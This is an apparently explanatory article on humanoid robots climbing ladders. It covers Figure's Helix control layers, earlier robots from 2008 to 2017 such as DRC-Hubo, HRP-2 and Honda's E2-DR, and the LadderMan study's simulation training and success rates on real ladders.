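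Figure trained the camera-guided policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, on thousands of randomized terrains that included staircases, then ran the same network on real stairs. The company says the robot needed no further training, site calibration or operator adjustments, and that it coped with changes in lighting. The result is plausible because Figure had reported the same kind of transfer for walking a year earlier. The April update shows that the method worked on some real stairs, but its reliability is unknown because Figure did not publish the number of staircases, attempts or falls.

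### One rung, layer by layer

The following reconstruction assumes that all three layers ran during the ladder climb as Figure describes them and that System 1 chose the holds, neither of which Figure has confirmed. It also assumes that the robot moves one limb at a time, that the rungs are 30 cm apart and that each movement takes one second.

The robot stands with both feet on one rung and both hands on a higher one, and its right hand is about to move up.

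1. System 2 has already interpreted the instruction and set the goal of climbing. At the original Helix's rate, it renews this goal every 111 to 143 milliseconds, or seven to nine times during the movement, with hardly any change.
2. System 1 issues a new set of joint targets every 5 milliseconds. The first targets shift the body so that the left hand and the feet can carry the load. Later ones open the right hand, raise it and bring it to the next rung. Over the whole second there are 200 sets of targets, and the hand travels an average of 1.5 mm per set.
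3. System 0 issues a motor command every millisecond, so there are five commands for each set of targets. The targets may stay the same for all five, but the robot's measured state does not. When the right hand lets go of a vertical ladder, the pull on the left hand rises from about 75 N to 150 N and the body starts to swing. System 0 can respond at the next command, without waiting for new targets.
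4. Over the last few centimetres, System 1 guides the hand with the palm camera and then the fingertip sensors, and closes the fingers.

The movement takes 1,000 motor commands. To climb one rung, the robot has to repeat the process for the other hand and both feet, for a total of four seconds, 800 sets of joint targets and 4,000 motor commands.

These rates matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose the left hand slips off while the right is still in the air. With its centre of mass 0.3 m out from the ladder and 0.9 m above its feet, the robot starts to topple backwards. Treating its mass as concentrated at that point gives an angular acceleration of

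9.8 × 0.3 / (0.3² + 0.9²) ≈ 3.3 radians per second squared.

At the height of the hands, 1.2 m above the feet, the body then moves about 2 cm away from the ladder in the first tenth of a second and 8 cm in the first fifth of a second. The fingers soon cannot reach the rung again unless the arm moves too. In a tenth of a second, System 0 can send 100 commands and System 1 can send 20 sets of targets, but System 2 can set at most one new goal, so the two faster layers would have to keep the robot from falling.

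The robot may take longer than a millisecond to react, even though System 0 issues 1,000 commands per second, because the sensors, the network and the motors each add a delay. Figure has not published the total delay. Images also arrive less often than commands are issued. If the cameras run at 60 frames per second, a typical rate for video, System 0 would issue 16 or 17 commands for each new image. A fast recovery would therefore depend mainly on proprioception.

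### From stairs to ladders

The April update shows a robot placing its feet on solid steps. Climbing a ladder also requires the hands to find, grip and pull on rungs, which the update does not describe. Ladders were added to the list of terrain only in the August press coverage. TechRepublic writes that the climb "follows a recent update" to System 0, which gives the order of events but does not establish that the update made the climb possible.

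Figure could have controlled the climb in at least three ways.

Figure's engineers could have added ladders to the simulated terrains and trained System 0 to use its hands as well as its feet. Figure's April remark that stairs were only a first use supports this possibility. The timing also fits, since three months passed between the update and the video. Ladders are easy to generate by computer because angle, rung spacing and rung thickness describe most of them. Researchers outside Figure had already used simulation to train a Unitree G1 to climb ladders, so the method can work in principle.

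Gripping a rung is harder to simulate than placing a foot on a step, because the simulator has to reproduce how the fingers wrap around the rung and how much force they can hold before they slip. The inputs Figure has published for System 0 also don't include the palm cameras or fingertip sensors. Figure may have connected them, simplified the grip to a hook, or left control of the fingers to System 1.

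Figure taught the original Helix its skills by training System 1 on demonstrations, and a single task may not need much data. For sorting packages, Figure found that 8 hours of carefully selected demonstrations were enough. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* announced another household task just over a month after Helix 02's release. System 1 also has the sensors a climbing hand needs.

However, demonstrations on a ladder would be hard to collect. If one climb takes 30 seconds, 8 hours of data would require 960 successful climbs. An operator would have to steer all four limbs remotely without feeling the rungs, and each serious mistake could damage the robot. Recordings of people might help, as Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a version of Helix that learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone. But video shows only where a climber's hands and feet go, not how hard they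 pull or push.

Small errors would also add up. Climbing five rungs takes 20 limb movements. If errors are independent, a policy that gets each movement right 97% of the time would complete 54% of climbs without a mistake. A robot on a floor can often step back and try again, but on a ladder it can do so only while its other holds are secure.

Even with a well-trained System 1, System 0 would have to keep the robot balanced on the rungs. If System 0 had been trained only on floors and stairs, its training would not have covered the forces on a ladder. Demonstrations alone are therefore the least likely explanation, although Figure could have combined them with ladder training for System 0.

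Figure could have trained a separate network for the ladder and switched to it at the foot of the climb. The company did something similar within two months of the video. Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), published on 30 September, describes how it disposed of old robots by having them jump into molten steel at a foundry in Finland. The team trained "a new AI model in simulation" for the jump, using stunt artists' movements as a reference. For a ladder, it could have used recordings of people climbing.

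Figure also trains separate policies for ordinary tasks. Helix 2.5, the next major version, appeared on 17 September, and Adcock (2026) posted four hours of footage of it working in 30 rented homes. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) explains that Figure started with one shared network and fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on data for each task, to produce three networks for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds. Each kept the same parameters in every home. Figure calls all of these networks Helix, so the robot could have climbed using Helix, as TechRepublic reports, and still have had a separate policy for the ladder.

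Helix 2.5 is also relevant to whether the ladder was familiar to the robot. 华尔街见闻 reports that earlier Helix systems, including Helix 02, needed training data collected where the robots would work. Helix 2.5 removed that requirement. In its tests, the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, though it had learned the three chores elsewhere. The shared network had first trained on a large collection of human behaviour called Index. According to PyTorchKR, policies completed 35 of 420 trials without that training and 237 with it.

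All of this came after the ladder climb. If Figure taught System 1 to climb in August by its usual method, the robot had probably practised on that ladder. If Figure instead used a policy trained in simulation, like the one for stairs, the robot would not have needed that practice. The report in 华尔街见闻 covers Helix 2.5 in detail but mentions neither ladders nor System 0.

Training in simulation is the most plausible explanation for the climb, because it spares the robot hundreds of falls and Figure also used it for walking, stairs and, soon afterwards, the jump. The published evidence does not show whether this training produced a more capable System 0 or a separate policy for ladders alone. Only a separate policy would have to take over from the walking software at the start of the climb and hand control back at the end. Figure 03 seems to have started from the floor, so the video may include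 the first switch, but an automatic switch would not be visible.

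## Humanoid robots that climbed ladders between 2008 and 2017

Robots began learning to climb ladders by trial and error in simulation in about 2024. Before that, engineers usually worked out where each hand and foot would go and programmed the robot to put them there. Between 2008 and 2017, at least six machines with two arms and two legs got some or all of the way up a real ladder. The climbs differed most in how steep the ladder was and how much people helped.

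*The Motion Generation of Stable Vertical Ladder Climbing Capable of Recognizing Rungs* (Sun, 2018) reviews earlier ladder climbers, the oldest of which is LCR-1, a 1989 machine with a gripper on each of its four limbs. LCR-1 was not a humanoid, because its limbs were telescoping arms. Its makers published few details about it.

### The gorilla-type robot of 2008

Gorilla-III was 1.0 m tall, weighed 22 kg and could also swing from bar to bar like an ape. It climbed a vertical ladder at up to 5 cm per second, or about six seconds per rung for rungs 30 cm apart. Its software checked each grip by reading the output voltage of the joints, presumably because a motor works harder when it closes on a rung. Sun calls it the first influential robot to climb a ladder in a nearly human manner, though its gorilla proportions make it a borderline humanoid.

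Its builders tried three gaits, which Vaillant and colleagues list as transverse, pace and trot. In a pace, the hand and foot on the same side move together. In a trot, each hand moves with the opposite foot. Both are two-beat gaits, and with only two holds the robot's body can turn about the line between them. On a vertical ladder, gravity turns the body with a torque of

*M* = *W* × *d* × sin *θ*

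where *W* is the robot's weight, *d* is the distance from the ladder out to its centre of mass, and *θ* is the angle between the line and the vertical. Gorilla-III weighed about 216 N. If its centre of mass was 0.15 m out and the line leaned by 20 degrees, as it might in a trot, the torque was about 11 newton-metres. In a pace, the supporting hand can be directly above the supporting foot. The angle is then zero, and gravity does not turn the body about the line at all.

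This may explain why the researchers ran the pace at constant speed but the trot with acceleration. A trotting robot has to counter the turning with its grips or by moving its body.

Lu, Aoyama and colleagues, from the same group, called the earlier climbing motion "not stable" in *Vertical ladder climbing motion of pace gait with body motion control* (2009) and added controlled body movement to the pace gait.

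### The DARPA ladder of December 2013

DARPA, the American defence research agency, started its Robotics Challenge because of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when radiation kept workers from reaching a valve that could have vented hydrogen. Sixteen teams brought robots to the Trials at a racetrack in Homestead, Florida, on 20 and 21 December 2013. One of the eight equally weighted tasks was climbing an industrial ladder with nine rungs. According to DARPA's *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown* (2013), each team had one attempt at each task and 30 minutes to complete it.

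People directed the robots from a distance, and DARPA varied the connection speed to find out how much the robots could do by themselves. An operator who steers every joint needs a constant flow of images and commands, while a robot that can carry out a whole step needs only occasional approval. The robots also trailed cables. The programme's manager, Gill Pratt, said afterwards that the next contest should replace the cables with wireless links and on-board power, and that he wanted "more task-level autonomy".

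Every team chose the ladder that leaned at 60 degrees and had rungs 10 cm deep. The deep rungs helped with balance because a robot standing in the middle of one could move its point of support 5 cm forwards or backwards. This gave S-One, the 95 kg robot from the Tokyo company SCHAFT, a righting torque of up to 47 newton-metres in each direction. On a rung 17 mm thick, it would have had about 8.

That footing and the shallow slope let S-One climb without using its arms. SCHAFT won the Trials with 27 of 32 points, and DARPA (2013) recognised it as the best team on the ladder, based on points and speed. According to the University of Illinois project page, SCHAFT's ladder was "specially modified", with the rails removed. The page comes from a rival team, which had an interest in mentioning the change. Removing the rails took away an obstacle for a wide robot, and the loss of a possible handhold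 did not matter to a robot that climbed without its hands.

### DRC-Hubo's climb and fall

KAIST, a South Korean university, built DRC-Hubo, a humanoid about 1.4 m tall that weighed 54 kg. Two teams used the design at the Trials: KAIST's own team and Team HUBO, a group of universities led by Drexel University in Philadelphia.

*Robust ladder-climbing with a humanoid robot* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes Team HUBO's method. The planning software used a model of the ladder to plan a whole-body movement from the floor to the top that kept the hands and feet on their holds, avoided collisions and stayed within the motors' torque limits. During the climb, a compliance controller let the joints give a little under unexpected force, so that a hand a few millimetres out of place would settle on the rung instead of pushing the robot off it. In tests before the Trials, DRC-Hubo got onto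 a similar industrial ladder, climbed it and got off at the top.

The team had also used its planner to help specify the robot. *A Stability-Estimator to Unify Humanoid Locomotion* (Ellenberg, 2014), a Drexel doctoral thesis, reports simulations on ladders at 70 to 90 degrees with rungs 20 to 35 cm apart. With a modified model of Hubo+, an earlier robot in the same family, the planner found a way onto the ladder in 73.8% of cases and a complete climb in 70.2%. Most failures occurred in getting onto the ladder. Once the simulated robot was on it, the planner completed the climb about 95% of the time.

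Grip was another weakness. Ellenberg's thesis shows a real Hubo+ hand holding 4.5 kg, next to a simulated hand with a finger torque of 1.6 newton-metres. In another simulation, the robot got onto a 70-degree ladder and took one step with up to 4.0 newton-metres of finger torque, two and a half times as much. DRC-Hubo had stronger hands, each able to hold about 7 kg, or 67 N. On a vertical ladder, a pull of a quarter of its weight would have been about 130 N, but the 60-degree ladder did not put that load on its hands.

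At the Trials, DRC-Hubo climbed eight of the nine rungs, then fell after one hand missed its hold. DARPA had limited the video link, so the remote operators could not see the miss and told the robot to go on to the next step. In an earlier practice run, operators had noticed and corrected an error during the climb, according to the University of Illinois page.

The robot planned and carried out its own movements, but people decided when each step was good enough to continue, and they needed a clear picture to judge this. Evidently no automatic check stopped the robot when its hand closed without gripping anything. Gorilla-III had used its joint voltages for such a check five years earlier.

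KAIST's team used the same strategy the next day and climbed the whole ladder. The project page dates the fall to 21 December and KAIST's success to the day after, but the Trials ended on the 21st, so the fall probably happened on the 20th. Robots of the same design made two attempts with this strategy, reaching the top once and falling once, which is the nearest thing to a success rate from the contest.

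According to Vaillant and colleagues, no other team got up the ladder. Several of the others used Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics.

The Finals in June 2015 replaced the ladder with a short flight of ordinary stairs. KAIST won with a later version of DRC-Hubo that could switch between walking and rolling on wheels. The team's leader, Jun Ho Oh, told IEEE Spectrum that walking on two legs was still not very stable: "One single thing goes wrong, the result is catastrophic."

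#### Measuring balance on a ladder

Ellenberg's thesis also addresses the lack of a suitable balance test for ladder climbing. Engineers usually judge a walking robot's balance by its *zero-moment point*, the point on the floor where the ground's push would have to act to keep the robot from tipping. The robot is stable if this point lies within the area enclosed by its feet. On a vertical ladder, the holds are stacked above one another and enclose almost no area when seen from above, so a robot would fail this test even with a secure grip. The test also doesn't account for how hard a hand can pull before it slips.

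Ellenberg instead added up the forces and torques the holds could supply, within the limits of grip and friction, and checked whether the total could balance gravity. In simulation, this method agreed with the zero-moment point on flat ground and could also predict stability on a vertical ladder when both hands and both feet were holding on. Balancing is easier with four holds, however, and a climber must let go with at least one limb to move along the ladder.

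### HRP-2 on a vertical ladder, 2014

The Japanese robot HRP-2 had already climbed two steps of an inclined ladder in another group's work when French and Japanese researchers put it on a vertical one. They decided not to modify the robot or the ladder, which met an industrial standard and had rungs 30 cm apart and 17 mm thick.

Before the climb, a planner used a model of the robot, the ladder and the surroundings to produce a sequence of postures, each with its own set of holds. Each posture had to keep the robot balanced while standing still, without overloading a joint or letting a hold slip. The researchers could also solve for all the postures at once, treating each as a separate robot and making neighbouring robots share the holds that did not change. This let the planner accept a slightly awkward posture early on if it made a later reach easier.

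A *finite state machine*, a program that moves through a fixed list of stages, then divided each change of hold into smaller tasks: shift the weight, open the gripper, move the hand, touch the rung, close the gripper. It could adjust those tasks when the real world differed slightly from the plan.

The third part was an optimiser that ran during the climb. At every control step it chose the joint accelerations and contact forces that minimised

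Σ *wᵢ* ‖*Eᵢ*‖²

Here *Eᵢ* is how far the robot would miss one of its goals, such as bringing the right hand to the next rung, and the weight *wᵢ* is that goal's importance. The solution also had to keep the motors within their torque limits, keep the holding hands and feet in place, prevent the limbs from hitting each other or the ladder, and ensure enough friction at every hold. Solving the problem took about a millisecond on a laptop, which is also the interval between motor commands from Figure's System 0.

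For a moving hand, the goal behaved like a damped spring. If *e* is the remaining distance to the target and *v* is the hand's speed towards it, the desired acceleration is

*a* = *k* × *e* − 2√*k* × *v*

The pull towards the target grows with distance and the braking grows with speed, balanced so that the hand arrives quickly without overshooting. If the stiffness *k* is 25 per second squared and the hand starts at rest 10 cm away, it initially accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and is about 4 mm from the target after one second.

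#### Where the hardware got in the way

HRP-2's ankles contained soft shock absorbers that let the body lean in ways the joint sensors could not measure. The robot's standard balance software dealt with this but was designed for flat ground, so the researchers switched it off. They estimated the lean from a motion sensor and the known geometry of the holds. When the controller corrected the whole error at once, the robot fell or began to oscillate, so they made the controller correct it gradually. They also had the controller push a gripper further onto its rung whenever the contact force dropped too low.

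The researchers tested the climb in stages. HRP-2 first performed the climbing motions while hanging in the air. It then climbed the entire ladder by replaying the planned movements while a person stood behind it and adjusted its grippers by hand. Vaillant and colleagues write that the helper compensated for the robot's weak grip but did not help lift it or place its feet.

HRP-2 climbed up and down with the optimiser running and nobody intervening only after that, and for no more than two rungs. The robot normally touched a rung with the base of its gripper to make sure of it before closing the fingers. At the third reach, its left arm and left leg were already fully stretched and it could not get close enough to do this, so an operator positioned and closed the gripper by remote control. Lines from an overhead trolley secured the robot during the trials. In one trial, the cover of its left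 knee caught on a rung as the leg left the ground, and the strain made the motor cut out.

Vaillant and colleagues wrote that no humanoid had previously shown it could climb a vertical ladder. They cited the gorilla-type robot in the same paper, so they evidently did not count it as a humanoid. Their claim is also about capability. HRP-2 had the strength to climb a whole ladder and the control to climb two rungs, but it never showed both in the same climb.

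*Multi-contact vertical ladder climbing with an HRP-2 humanoid* (Vaillant, Kheddar and colleagues, *Autonomous Robots*, 2016) gave a much longer account of the work and drew a slightly bolder conclusion. In 2014 the researchers had confirmed that the robot had the "power capability" for real industrial ladders. In 2016 they wrote of its "kinematic and power capabilities", which adds that its limbs could make the necessary movements. This is surprising, because the climb had ended when the arm could not reach. The researchers had planned new grippers and longer limbs for the robot's next version, but the change of wording is not evidence of a longer unaided climb.

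### Honda's robots, 2015 to 2017

At a conference in Hamburg in 2015, Honda engineers presented an experimental humanoid designed to climb ladders and based on the company's ASIMO. It climbed a vertical ladder and could step between the ladder and a narrow catwalk. Ackerman and Guizzo, in *Honda Using Experimental New ASIMO for Disaster Response Research*, wrote that they had never seen a robot do this, and described the climb as fairly brisk. The robot did not appear to need a power cable.

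Stepping off at the top matters because people normally climb ladders to get somewhere. It is also awkward, because at the highest point of the climb the robot has to move from the rungs to a flat surface, where it must balance differently.

Honda's controller continually estimated the robot's actual posture and adjusted the positions of the next holds to match. For example, if the body had sagged 2 cm below its planned height, a hand following the original plan would arrive 2 cm too low, so the controller would raise the hand's target by 2 cm. This kept an error in one reach from carrying over into later ones. Ackerman and Guizzo don't mention a camera in this process, and the controller may have used only joint and motion sensors.

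Another Honda study followed in 2016. According to Sun, the robot took 10 seconds per rung, and its planner accounted for the forces from the body's own acceleration. HRP-2's planner had required each posture to be stable at a standstill. Ten seconds per rung is slow for a person, but the DARPA contest allowed 200 seconds.

Honda's E2-DR of 2017 was closer to a working machine. Design World gives its height as a little over 5 feet 5 inches (165 cm) and its weight as 187 pounds (85 kg), with a battery that lasted 90 minutes. Its body was only 25 cm thick, to fit through narrow gaps in industrial plants. The engineers didn't give it dexterous hands because they expected it to use specially made tools, so its hands only had to hold a tool or a rung. Figure, by contrast, has designed fingertips for handling delicate objects.

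E2-DR could move between ladder and floor forwards or sideways. It also climbed up and down a vertical ladder in heavy artificial or natural rain of 26 mm per hour. Rain makes climbing harder because water reduces the friction that the feet depend on and can interfere with cameras and electronics.

The list of E2-DR's abilities in Design World comes from Honda's own paper and omits the number of climbs, the failures and what an operator did. Sun, who also worked on ladder climbing and reviewed the field in 2018, found that Honda had disclosed little about how E2-DR climbed. The results suggest that E2-DR was the most capable ladder-climbing humanoid of the period, but outsiders could not check how independent it was.

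### WAREC-1, a robot that felt for the rungs

WAREC-1, built at Waseda University in Tokyo, was 1.69 m tall and weighed 155 kg. Its four limbs were identical, and each could serve as an arm or a leg, so it was not a humanoid in the usual sense. Each limb ended in a hook, with grooves beside it that kept the limb from slipping off. Flat feet, like those of HRP-2 and Honda's robot, can slip. WAREC-1 was slim enough to climb inside the safety cage that surrounds many fixed ladders.

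Even with such a design, Sun explains, a limb has to reach the rung by the right path. A hook moving up has to rise past the rung and then come down on it, because it would hit the rung if it approached from below. Sun therefore planned the path separately from the timing, so the hook could follow a safe route at whatever speed the motors allowed.

Two small proximity sensors on each hook measured the distance to nearby objects. As the hook passed the rung, the robot used the readings to work out the rung's actual position and tilt, then corrected the final part of the movement. In experiments, Sun fitted attachments to a ladder to make one rung too high and another too high and crooked, and WAREC-1 climbed past them. According to the thesis, nobody had previously claimed that a robot could recognise rungs of varying or unknown dimensions.

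WAREC-1 normally moved one limb at a time, but it could also climb by pacing, which was faster. Uneven load between the supporting hand and foot was one of the main causes of failure in this gait, so Sun added a controller that used the force sensors in the limbs to balance the load. The robot still could not work with its hands while on the ladder, and Sun's method applied only to ladders that followed Japanese standards and did not bend or break during the climb.

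### What the methods had in common

| Robot | Ladder | How it dealt with errors | People's part in the climb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla-III, 2008 | Vertical | Checked grips by joint voltage | None described | Climbed, but not stably |
| DRC-Hubo, Team HUBO, 2013 | 60°, with rails | Joints that gave way slightly | Remote operators approved steps | 8 of 9 rungs, then fell |
| DRC-Hubo, KAIST, 2013 | 60°, with rails | Same strategy | Remote operators | Whole ladder |
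| S-One, SCHAFT, 2013 | 60°, rails removed | Not described | Remote operators | Whole ladder without arms |
| HRP-2, 2014 | Vertical | Touched rungs before gripping; corrected its lean | None for two rungs; help with the grippers beyond that | Two rungs unaided |
| Honda's experimental robot, 2015–16 | Vertical | Moved later holds to suit its posture | None described | Several rungs, and on and off a catwalk |
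| E2-DR, 2017 | Vertical, in rain | Not described | None described | Up and down |
| WAREC-1, 2018 thesis | Vertical, some rungs out of place | Measured rungs at close range | None described | Climbed irregular ladders |

In the methods published in detail, the robot started with a description of the ladder. DRC-Hubo's planner needed a ladder model, HRP-2's assumed that everything around the robot was known, and WAREC-1 relied on a national standard. This is reasonable in a power station, where the ladders appear on drawings, but a ladder may not match its drawing exactly. The rungs of HRP-2's ladder were 300 mm apart with a tolerance of 4 mm. If every gap were too large by that amount, the fifth rung up would be 20 mm above its calculated position, which is more than the thickness of the rung. Random errors would partly cancel out, typically leaving a difference of 9 mm or less. Because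 the errors can add up from rung to rung, they matter much more in a climb of ten rungs than in a climb of two.

Planning the holds in advance let engineers check that no motor would overheat or exceed its limit and, if the model included the knee cover, that no knee would hit a rung. It also made failures much easier to explain than those of a trained network. When HRP-2 stopped at the third reach, the researchers could trace the failure to the length of its limbs.

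The plans were also of little use when something unexpected happened. HRP-2's optimiser treated every existing hold as fixed, an assumption that failed if a foot slipped. The robot's stiff joints added to the problem. Vaillant and colleagues only nudged it lightly during the trials, and they expected a strong push to make it lose its holds because a robot of this kind reacts "like a rock". Requiring every posture to be stable at a standstill helped avoid slips but slowed the climb, and Honda could relax that requirement only with a planner that included dynamic forces.

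Vision played a small part in these climbs. DRC-Hubo's remote operators used its cameras but had too little bandwidth to see the missed hold. WAREC-1 could carry ten optional depth cameras, but it found the rungs with short-range sensors. E2-DR had cameras and 3D sensors in its hands and a laser scanner in its head, but Honda did not say whether they guided the climb. The HRP-2 researchers concluded that "vision is clearly necessary" because the robot's estimate of its own posture remained slightly wrong even after their corrections.

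## A measured experiment in learned ladder climbing

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich used reinforcement learning to teach ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to climb ladders. They trained the policy in simulation and ran it on the real robot with no further training. ANYmal succeeded in about 90% of attempts on ladders at 70 to 90 degrees, and it kept climbing through disturbances that the simulation had not included.

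ANYmal's hooked feet, much like the limbs of WAREC-1, could hang on a rung without grip strength. The robot also didn't have to find the rungs. Zhao and colleagues point out that it relied on known ladder dimensions and on motion capture, in which external cameras track a moving body.

In June 2026, two months before Figure's video, Zhao and colleagues from Amazon's Frontier AI & Robotics group and four American universities presented LadderMan, a system that let an unmodified Unitree G1 climb three real ladders. The robot used its own camera to find the rungs, and the researchers counted its failures.

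### One recorded climb, many ladders

Humanoids that learn only by trial and error tend to rely on their legs and make little use of their arms. Copying a person avoids this, but recording people on every type of ladder would be slow. Zhao and colleagues recorded a single climb, on a ladder at 65.5 degrees with rungs 24.8 cm apart. They manually marked when each hand and foot was touching a rung.

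An exact copy of that climb works only on a matching ladder. If the rungs are 30 cm apart, each gap is 5.2 cm larger than in the recording, so by the third rung a hand repeating the recorded motion is almost 16 cm short. The researchers therefore trained a separate *expert policy* for each of several combinations of angle and spacing. Each expert started from the same recording, and its rewards allowed it to deviate where the ladder required.

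The tracking reward pays the robot for moving like the recorded climber:

*r* = (*ω* / 2) × exp(−*σE*ᵤ / 2) + *ω* × exp(−*σE*ₗ)

*E*ᵤ is the difference between the robot's upper body and the recorded one, and *E*ₗ is the same for the lower body. The weight *ω* sets how much the reward matters, and *σ* sets how quickly it shrinks as the difference grows. Because of the two halvings, a small upper-body error reduces the reward only a quarter as much as an equal lower-body error. The legs therefore keep the recorded stepping pattern, while the hands can go wherever the rungs are.

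A contact reward guides each hand and foot to its rung:

*r* = *ω* × *c* × exp(−*d* / *τ*) + (1 − *c*)

*d* is the distance from the hand or foot to its target point on the rung. The switch *c* is 1 when the recorded climber had that limb on a rung and 0 when the limb was in the air. Zhao and colleagues set both *ω* and *τ* to 0.3. With distances in metres and *c* at 1, the formula gives a reward of 0.30 for a hand exactly on target, 0.21 for one 10 cm away and 0.11 for one 30 cm away. When *c* is 0, distance doesn't affect the reward, so the limb can swing freely.

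The software calculates the target points from the dimensions of the simulated ladder. On the ladder with 30 cm gaps, the targets move up with the rungs, and only the timing of the contacts still comes from the recording.

A third reward depends on the distance between the robot's pelvis and its goal on the ladder, which keeps the body moving upwards. The main text defines this reward as the distance itself, which would reward the robot for staying away from the goal. The training code presumably reverses the sign or puts the distance inside an exponential, as the other rewards do.

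Penalties discourage slipping feet, hard footfalls and joints at the limits of their range. The simulator also stops an attempt when the robot has lost a required contact for more than 30 steps, which is 0.6 seconds at the real robot's rate of 50 commands per second. This saves the computing time needed to simulate falls.

To find out which rewards were necessary, the researchers trained experts for three ladders:

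| Rewards used in training | 55°, 20 cm apart | 65.5°, 24.8 cm apart (recorded ladder) | 70°, 30 cm apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying | Failed | Learned | Failed |
| Without the contact reward | Failed | Learned | Failed |
| Without the climbing reward | Learned | Learned | Failed |
| All rewards | Learned | Learned | Learned |

Each entry records only whether the robot learned to climb at all, so the table does not show how reliable the resulting experts were. The pattern still makes sense, because the recorded movements were least suited to the steep ladder with wide gaps. The robot needed every reward to learn that ladder, while ordinary copying was enough on the ladder in the recording.

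Training each expert took only one graphics processor, which simulated 4,096 robots at once, about a fiftieth of the number Figure used for System 0. The simulator varied the weight of the robot's parts by up to 10%, the ladder's angle by up to one degree and the rung spacing by up to 1 cm. It also varied the coefficient of friction from 0.3, just above what a foot needs on a vertical ladder in the earlier calculation, to 7.2, far more than an ordinary sole provides.

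### Merging the experts

The experts could not run on a real robot because they needed the ladder's exact position, which came from the simulator. Zhao and colleagues used them to train a single new policy, whose only inputs are data from the G1's own sensors and the command to go up or down.

The simplest way to teach the new policy would be to record the experts climbing and train it to copy them, but small mistakes would then grow. If a hand landed 2 cm off and the body leaned a little to compensate, the robot would be in a posture that never occurred in the recordings. With no example to follow, it would make a larger mistake.

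A method called DAgger reduces this problem. The new policy controls the simulated robot, and the training software records what the relevant expert would have done in each situation that arises, including those caused by the policy's mistakes. The new policy therefore also learns how an expert would get out of an awkward posture.

Imitation still has a limit, because there are experts for only some ladders. The researchers therefore combined it with reinforcement learning and trained the policy to minimise

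*J* = *R* + *λ* × *D*

*R* falls as the robot earns more of the rewards described above. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's choice of actions differs from the expert's and is zero when they match. The weight *λ* shrinks during training, so the policy mostly copies the expert at first, which avoids thousands of early attempts that would fail. Later the rewards dominate, and the policy can learn to handle ladders that no expert covers.

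### Finding the rungs in a depth image

The policy receives a very coarse depth image of the ladder, with 60 by 80 pixels, or 4,800 distances. If the image spans 58 degrees from top to bottom, which is typical for the G1's camera, one row of pixels covers about 1.7 cm at a distance of one metre. At that distance, each of the 17 mm rungs that HRP-2 climbed would fill a single row. The 8 cm deep rungs of ladders A and B would each fill several rows when seen from above.

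Engineers often deal with the flaws in real depth images by adding many types of artificial noise during training, hoping that some will resemble the real noise. Zhao and colleagues cleaned up the real images instead. They switched off the camera's infrared projector and passed its two greyscale views to a ready-made stereo model, Wen, Dewan and Birchfield's *Fast-FoundationStereo* (2025). The model can estimate depth in scenes unlike those it trained on, and it runs fast enough for live use while being only slightly less accurate than the best slow models. The policy then needed little artificial noise in training, just small random errors in the distances and a 5% chance that any pixel would be missing.

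The policy treats everything more than 2 m away as if it were at 2 m. A cluttered wall 3 m behind the ladder therefore looks flat, which removes some of the confusing detail visible between the rungs.

Real ladders have handrails, braces and supports in many shapes, and a simulation can include only some of them. Even with cleaner images, a policy might learn to judge its position from the simulated rails and then go wrong on a ladder with different ones. During training, the researchers therefore blanked out everything except the rungs with a probability of 10%, so that the policy could not depend on the rails. They call this technique *rung-focused masking*.

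The G1's camera is not rigidly mounted, so the researchers also shifted the simulated camera by up to 1 cm and turned it by up to 1.5 degrees. A 1.5-degree turn shifts the robot's estimate of the position of a rung one metre away by 2.6 cm.

Zhao and colleagues also built a more accurate simulated model of the G1's hands, feet and shins. Publicly available models represent these parts as simple blocks, which is good enough for walking on a floor. But on a ladder, the shins often touch the rungs, and small differences in shape change where and when they touch. The researchers consider the shape of the simulated body an often overlooked condition for success on a real ladder.

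### Results on three real ladders

The researchers tested the complete system ten times on each ladder, starting from slightly different positions. They repeated the tests with one component removed at a time.

| Version | Ladder A | Ladder B | Ladder C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 22 of 30 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 30 |
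| Depth images without the stereo model | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 30 |
| No rung-focused masking | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |

The complete system did best on ladder A, where the researchers had recorded the reference climb. Ten trials are too few to rank ladders B and C. Removing an ingredient had a much larger effect, and two of the three ingredients concern what the robot sees.

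The result for masking is surprising because masking altered only about a tenth of the training images. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures without masking to rail shapes missing from the simulation. That explanation is plausible, but they do not report training each version more than once, and a single unlucky training run could exaggerate the effect.

The weaker versions also show that one successful climb is little evidence of reliability. Without the stereo model, the robot still climbed ladder A three times in ten, and a video of any of those climbs could have looked convincing. At that success rate, a robot has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

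In the timed comparison with a person, the robot climbed only three rungs up and three rungs down, so its feet rose about 75 cm. If each of the 30 trials covered the same distance and every rung was equally risky, the 60% success rate on ladder B would mean about 92% per rung and a 43% chance of getting up a ten-rung ladder. For ladder A, the chance of climbing ten rungs would be 84%. These estimates are too low if most failures happened while the robot was getting onto the ladder, as they did in Ellenberg's simulations of Hubo+. Zhao and colleagues do not break the failures down by stage or say whether a successful trial included the descent.

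### Simulated ladders and a robot that could not see

The researchers used simulation to test many more ladders than they could build. They combined four angles from 55 to 70 degrees with six rung spacings from 20 to 30 cm, and ran 100 attempts on each of the 24 combinations. They also varied the size and shape of the rungs.

The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time at spacings of 24 to 28 cm and angles of 55 to 65 degrees. Near the edges of the range, its average success rate fell to about 57%.

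Real ladders were harder than these results suggest. Ladder C, at 64.8 degrees with steps 25.5 cm apart, is well inside the easy region, but the robot failed on it three times in ten. Its steps were 20 cm deep, compared with 8 cm on the other two, so some feature other than angle and spacing may have caused the failures. Simulation would have predicted more failures on ladder B, which is steeper and has closer rungs, than on ladder C.

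For comparison, the researchers trained a camera-free policy to follow the recorded climb. It could sense its own joints and correct its balance, but it had no information about the ladder. Its best success rate was 49%, on a ladder similar to the one in the recording, and it almost never succeeded on most other ladders.

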